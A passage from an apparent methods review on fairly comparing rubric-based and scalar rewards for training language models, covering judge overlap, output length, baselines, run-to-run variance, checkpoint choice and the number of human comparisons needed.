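Training may also make a related judge less reliable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared a judge from the training judge's family with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the physicians' criteria. On the untrained model's answers, the related judge passed about a quarter of all the criteria when DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them. After training on the weighted sum, that share was nearly half.

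Overlap between the training judge and the evaluator biases the results less when both policies trained with the same judge model, as in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of holistic and rubric scoring. In a comparison with a scalar reward model, the overlap would favour the rubric, because only the rubric-trained policy has learned to score well with the evaluator.

The choice of judge can affect the conclusion even when the judge took no part in training. Rao and Callison-Burch compared research assistants from Google and OpenAI on 65 questions with fixed criteria. Google's scored higher with both judges, but the lead was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.003) and not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219).

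### Length and output limits

Long answers can help or hurt a policy, depending on the judge and the output limit. In *Judging the Judges*, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.2% on HealthBench with an output limit of 8,192 tokens. On a sample of 1,000 prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 20.8%, below the untrained policy's 26.6%. Nearly all its answers were about that long, so many were probably cut off. The untrained policy scored about the same in both tests, which suggests that the limit caused most of the drop.

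Penalising length during training can remove much of this problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the share of answers over 4,000 characters from 43% to 0.2% and raised the score on the same sample from 29.6% to 31.4%.

Length does not explain every difference between rewards, since halving the response limit barely restored appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. When that study compared policies under an equal budget of 2,048 tokens, ProRubric's answers beat the weighted sum's in 83% of decided medical pairs and 79% of decided science pairs. Papers should report an equal-budget comparison alongside each policy's average length.

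### Scalar baselines and training pairs

Comparing a rubric with an outdated scalar reward model makes the rubric look better. The checklist study used two reward models from 2024. One of them, a Skywork model, scored less than half as high as the best 2025 version on the hardest part of RM-Bench. No one seems to have measured how much of the checklist's lead on instruction following would remain against the newer model.

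A recent reward model can also be a weak baseline if it is a poor match for the policy, for example because it comes from a different model family.

DPO studies introduce another confound when each reward selects its own training pairs. The checklist study kept 40% of pairs for each reward but chose them by different rules. If two such selections were unrelated, the policies would share only 40% of their training pairs. The effect could favour either reward, but it is probably small, because changing the selection rule made little difference in that study. Researchers can remove it by training every policy on the same pairs and using the reward only to decide which response in each pair is chosen.

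### Training runs and checkpoints

Many studies train only one policy per reward, so readers can't tell a better reward from a lucky training run. Confidence intervals often hide this problem because they include only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

*Judging the Judges* tested the effect of excluding responses on which two judges disagreed by more than a set amount. The HealthBench score was 31.4% with no exclusions, 27.3% with 2% of responses excluded, and 33.0% with 5% excluded. Variation between training runs is a likelier cause of the 4-point drop than the exclusions, since excluding more responses raised the score. Yet the published intervals for 31.4% and 27.3% don't overlap.

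Results can vary widely between runs. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer over the weighted-sum policy's in 65.7% of decided medical pairs, with a spread of plus or minus 13.2 points over three runs.

The choice of checkpoint can also create or hide a difference. The same study repeated its medical training and measured appropriateness along the way.

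| Reward | Start | Step 50 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 55.8 | 35.9 | 23.8 |
| ProRubric | 55.8 | 50.3 | 35.3 |

ProRubric did better than the weighted sum at every checkpoint, but a weighted-sum policy stopped at step 50 would match a ProRubric policy trained to the end. In the HealthBench runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the final score of the policy trained with the stronger judge was about 4 points above that of the policy trained with the weaker judge, but only 2.3 points above the weaker-judge policy's peak. Picking the best checkpoint on the test prompts also favours the reward whose scores fluctuate more, so researchers should fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance and apply it to separate prompts.

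### Comparing the five arrangements

A fair test would train the same policy with all five kinds of reward and make three main comparisons.

| Comparison | What it measures | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic judge and whole-rubric score | Written criteria | Judge, judging tokens, reference answers |
| Whole-rubric score and factored reward with fixed weights | Separate scoring and the formula | Judge, judging tokens, criteria, stated weights |
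| Scalar reward model and factored reward with learned weights | Factoring, when the single score is strong | Preference pairs, base model, reference answers |

The factored reward differs from the whole-rubric score in two ways, because the judge assesses each criterion separately and a formula, rather than the judge, produces the overall score. An extra run could separate these effects by having the judge give a verdict on each criterion and then its own overall rating. If this run matched the factored reward and both beat the whole-rubric score, the benefit would come from considering the criteria separately, not from the formula.

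The scalar comparison is the hardest to make fair. The scalar reward model and the rubric's judge should start from the same base model, preferably one from the policy's family. Researchers should use the same preference pairs to train the scalar model and to fit the rubric's weights. A scalar model will gain more from millions of pairs than a few dozen weights can, but the test should keep this advantage because it is a real strength of scalar models. Before training the policy, researchers should check that the scalar model ranks the policy's own responses accurately and separates their scores clearly.

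Even then, the rubric's judge is given written criteria that the scalar model lacks. A second scalar model that takes the rubric as input along with each response would control for this difference. If it matched the factored reward, the benefit would come from the criteria and not from scoring them separately.

A fair test should give both scoring methods the same number of reasoning tokens. If ten separate verdicts take 600 tokens of written reasoning in total, the whole-rubric judge should also get 600, perhaps as the average of four ratings with 150 tokens each. Price is a poor substitute for token count. In *Judging the Judges*, grading one training run cost $18.42 with GPT-4o and $4.46 with two cheaper judges combined, yet training with the cheaper pair produced the better policy.

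A scalar reward model generates no text, so researchers can't directly match its token count to a rubric judge's. They could report its result with its normal compute, and again after using the compute it saves to sample more responses per prompt.

A fair test should also compare policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, because one reward may change a policy faster than another in the same number of steps. Researchers could save each policy at several fixed KL values and continue training until quality declines with every reward. This would also show which kind of reward fails first.

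### What to measure

Blind human preference should be the main measure, because an automatic judge may share a bias with one of the rewards. Yin and colleagues show that such a test is practical. Their benchmark scores came from GPT-OSS-120B, the same judge used to train the policies, so they also asked experts to compare answers without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Questions | RAR² preferred | Tie | Weighted sum preferred |
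|---|---|---|---|
| 100 medical | 72 | 19 | 9 |
| 100 legal and financial | 79 | 3 | 18 |

The experts' preferences confirm the direction of the benchmark gains. They also show that rubric scores are hard to interpret, since the same two rewards differed by only 3.5 points on HealthBench.

Held-out criteria would help explain the human preferences. People who have not seen the training rubrics should write these criteria, covering faults to avoid as well as content to include. An automatic judge could then score many more answers than people can, but it should come from a different model family than any model that judged responses, wrote rubrics or labelled preferences.

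### How many comparisons and training runs

Suppose people truly prefer one policy's answers in a share p of decided pairs, meaning pairs without a tie. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

decided pairs.

| True win rate | Decided pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
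| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 decided pairs, or about 980 prompts if a fifth of pairs end in ties. A test with three main comparisons should use a stricter significance level to limit false positives. Dividing the 5% level by three raises the requirement to about 1,040 decided pairs per comparison. The medical test of RAR² had 81 decided pairs, enough to detect its very large lead but far too few to detect a 55% win rate.

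These figures apply to two particular policies. To compare the rewards themselves, researchers must also allow for variation between training runs. If they train k policies with each reward and match them up, the variance of the average win rate is about

s²/k + 0.25/n

where s is the standard deviation of the true win rate from one matched pair of policies to another, and n is the total number of decided pairs. More human comparisons shrink only the second term.

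If s is 3 percentage points, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,100 decided pairs with ten policies per reward, 1,800 with five and 13,500 with three. With one or two policies per reward, no number of human comparisons is enough. These figures treat s as known, and estimating it from a few runs would raise them.

The variation, s, could be much larger than 3 points. If it were 13.2 points, matching the spread in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the test would need at least 55 policies per reward. Researchers should therefore estimate s in a small pilot before paying for expert comparisons.

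### Which controls the main studies include

None of the six studies in the table below includes a current scalar reward model. Gunjal and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* come closest to testing separate scoring, because both compare a whole-rubric score with a factored reward from the same judge. But in both, the factored reward uses more judgments per response.

*Chasing the Tail* and *C2* match the preference data better, but the scalar models in *Chasing the Tail* were weak, and *C2* did not train a scalar model.

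In the table, "partly" means that only some of a study's evaluations meet the condition. For example, *Judging the Judges* trained five policies per reward for its science test but reports no repeated runs for HealthBench.

| Study | Current scalar model | Whole-rubric and factored rewards, same judge | Equal number of judgments | Evaluator unrelated to training judge | Blind human comparison | Three or more training runs |
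|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist study | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Gunjal and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| *Judging the Judges* | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Yin and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
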